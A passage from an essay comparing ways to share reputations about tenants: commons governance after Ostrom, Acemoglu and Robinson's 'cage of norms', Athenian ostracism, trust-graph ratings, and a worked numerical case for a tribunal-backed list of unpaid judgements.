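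The third is a cheap and quick way to settle disputes. Irrigating farmers around Valencia take their disputes to a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. Its members are the officials the farmers elect to run the canals. They hear both sides without lawyers and decide at once, and the official from the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. Small penalties and cheap hearings work well together, because people accept a quick decision more readily if a wrong one costs them little.

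Ostrom also wanted monitors to answer to the users, and governments to respect the users' right to make their own rules. But she studied groups whose members shared a valuable resource and could often see what others took from it, while strangers looking for a flat in a large city share much less.

### The cage of norms

Not everyone in such a community helps to make the rules. In 1483 the people of Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from gaining any right to the common pasture. This protected the grass, but newcomers had no say in the rule. Customs can be much harsher, as in south-west China, where neighbours shunned some families as poisoners.

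The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the extreme case a "cage of norms". In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that societies without an effective state often avoid Hobbes's war through customs that tightly control what people may do, and that these customs weigh most heavily on women and others with little power. One of their examples is the Tiv of Nigeria, who had no central ruler and used accusations of witchcraft against people who were becoming too powerful. This helped prevent tyranny but also made it dangerous to stand out.

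On this account, people need a state strong enough to loosen the cage, for example by outlawing bondage or giving a shunned person somewhere to turn. But a state that strong can become despotic unless society is organised well enough to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the space between too little state and too much a narrow corridor. A country stays in it only if society grows stronger as the state does.

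Once a year, the citizens of ancient Athens could vote to hold an ostracism, in which each wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery. If at least 6,000 people took part, the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years, but he kept his property and could return afterwards. The citizens made the judgement, while the state counted the votes and enforced a penalty of fixed length. Voters did not need to prove that the man had done anything wrong, so although ostracism helped protect the city from powerful men, it did less to protect unpopular men from unfair exile.

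Ostrom's evidence and Acemoglu and Robinson's argument conflict less than they seem to. She shows that people can govern themselves without officials writing all their rules, while they show what can happen to people who have no voice in the rules or cannot leave. Their theory is harder to test, because the strength of a society is hard to measure separately from its success in restraining the state. Still, it suggests a workable limit on the state's role, since a state can forbid landlords to refuse people because of race or sex, and give tenants access to a court, without scoring anyone.

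### Ratings weighted by trust

Another way to combine judgements is a trust graph, which needs no single public score. It shows each user the ratings made by the people she trusts and by the people they trust, and gives ratings less weight with each step away from her.

Suppose Olga, a landlord, gives Ann a weight of 1. Each person passes on half of their weight, divided among everyone they trust. Ann trusts only Ben, so he gets 0.5. Ann rates a tenant 4 out of 5 and Ben rates him 1, so Olga sees a weighted average of 3. If the tenant opens 1,000 fake accounts that each rate him 5, a plain average rises to almost 5, but Olga still sees 3 because neither Ann nor Ben trusts those accounts.

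If Ben carelessly trusts one fake account, that account gets a weight of 0.25 and can pass on half of that to the other fake accounts. However many accounts the tenant creates, their combined weight can't exceed 0.5, and Olga sees a score of at most 3.5. This limit holds because each account divides the weight it passes on among the accounts it trusts. If each trusted account received half the weight instead, enough fake accounts would outweigh Ann and Ben. In 2005 the computer scientists Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation measure that treats all accounts alike can fully resist fake ones, but some measures that start from a particular user's point of view can.

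Such a system has no central score for anyone to control. Garcia Lopez (2020) argues in *Decentralize the feedback infrastructure!* that neither a company nor a state alone should control reputation services, and proposes open standards that would let many bodies run them together. But someone still has to write the formula and run the computers, and users may find it hard to notice when either changes.

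Trust graphs also have some of the faults of gossip. If Olga trusts only landlords who share her prejudices, the scores she sees will reflect those prejudices. People in different circles may never see the same ratings, and in the models of the donation game, cooperation can collapse when people disagree about who is in good standing. A trust graph therefore suits a choice that each user makes for herself, such as which plumber to call, better than a penalty that works only if many people join in. It can support such a penalty only if people's circles overlap a good deal.

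Nobody in the network has rated newcomers, so a family that has just moved from another country looks the same as 1,000 fake accounts. The system could let an employer or a charity vouch for newcomers, but that organisation would then gain some of the power of a central scorer.

Anyone can also work out roughly whom a person trusts by opening a new account, trusting only that person, and looking at the ratings that come through him. If a program infers trust from likes, a user who likes one good comment by someone with poor judgement will also give more weight to that person's opinions of others.

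### The tenant's case

A town with 20 landlords can rely on word of mouth, let the landlords keep a register, or have the city score every resident.

| | Word of mouth | Landlords' register | City score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Landlords make different mistakes, unless they copy one another or share a prejudice | Every landlord makes the same mistake | Every landlord makes the same mistake, and much of the score has nothing to do with renting |
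| Appeal | None, but a trusted witness can change one landlord's mind | Possible, if she learns of the entry | Possible, but the city reviews its own work unless a court can overrule it |
| Capture | An influential landlord can steer the talk | Landlords pay for it and write its rules | Whoever governs the city can change it |
| Abuse | Landlords can spread a grudge or a prejudice | Landlords can list tenants who complain about repairs | Officials can punish critics and add tests of obedience |

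The city score is the worst choice for this job. A landlord needs to know whether an applicant will pay the rent and look after the flat, and he can learn little about either from her parking fines or library books. A score can help someone who has never rented before, but a guarantor or a deposit can do that without rating everyone else. In the European Union, a city that used AI to produce such a score could also break the ban on social scoring.

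Choosing between word of mouth and the register is harder, because the register keeps out more bad tenants but leaves some good ones with nowhere to rent. The merchant judge and the diamond club suggest a compromise. A landlord who claimed that a tenant owed him money would go to a cheap and independent tribunal. If the tenant lost and paid within a month, the judgement would stay private. If she didn't pay, the tribunal would list the judgement until she did, or for a few years at most. Landlords could consult the list but would still make their own decisions.

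Suppose landlords bring claims against the same 83 tenants whom the register would have flagged. The tribunal upholds 80 percent of the claims against bad tenants and wrongly upholds 10 percent of those against good ones, so it rules against 36 bad tenants and about 4 good ones. If half of each group pay, 18 bad tenants and about 2 good ones go on the list. Suppose also that every landlord refuses everyone on the list and judges the rest by word of mouth, copying other landlords half the time.

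| Arrangement | Good tenants with nowhere to rent (of 950) | Bad tenants with nowhere to rent (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Word of mouth | 0 | 17 |
| List of unpaid judgements | 2 | 29 |
| Landlords' register | 38 | 45 |

Compared with word of mouth, the list keeps out 12 more bad tenants and 2 more good ones, so it is the better choice if housing a bad tenant does more than a sixth as much harm as leaving a good one with nowhere to live. Compared with the list, the register keeps out 16 more bad tenants but also 36 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if housing a bad tenant does more than 2.25 times as much harm as leaving a good one with nowhere to live. Missed rent and a ruined carpet seldom do that much harm, especially if the landlord holds a deposit, while a good tenant who has to leave town may lose her job as well as her home.

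The calculation leaves out the fees, the payments two good tenants make for damage they didn't do, and the payments 18 bad tenants make to their landlords, which neither of the other arrangements would ensure. It also ignores that people whom every landlord refuses still have to live somewhere. On these figures, the list is the best of the three arrangements for an ordinary town. Tenants and landlords should both have a say in what counts as a valid claim, because the landlords who enforce the list have little reason to protect tenants' interests.

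The choice depends on how far word of mouth reaches. In a village where every landlord already knows every tenant, word of mouth would be enough and the list would add little. The list would be worth more in a city with thousands of landlords, because gossip would hardly reach most of them and more bad tenants would find homes without it.

The number of landlords matters as much as the number of tenants. If three firms own all the flats in a town and copy one another nine times in ten, word of mouth shuts out about 31 good tenants, compared with 6 when there are 20 landlords who copy one another just as often. Tenants in the town with three firms would need the right to know the reason for each refusal and to appeal against it, whether or not anyone kept a list.

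Landlords may also share a prejudice. More gossip will not correct it, and a list of unpaid court judgements will not reveal it, because the landlords will refuse people who are not on the list. The town would then need a law against discrimination and records of refusals that a regulator can inspect.

A tenant could also do much worse than miss rent. Someone who has attacked people in a shared house may do far more than 2.25 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal would, which would justify warning other landlords even if he has paid compensation. But the warning should be based on a court's finding about the attacks, and landlords of shared houses need it more than someone letting a cottage.

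Finally, the list depends on the tribunal being quick and impartial. If cases take two years, landlords will go back to warning each other in private, or set up their own register. If the tribunal almost always sides with the claimant, the list becomes in effect a landlords' register with official backing. If it upheld every one of the same claims, the list would hold 19 good tenants instead of 2, even after half of the tenants it ruled against had paid.
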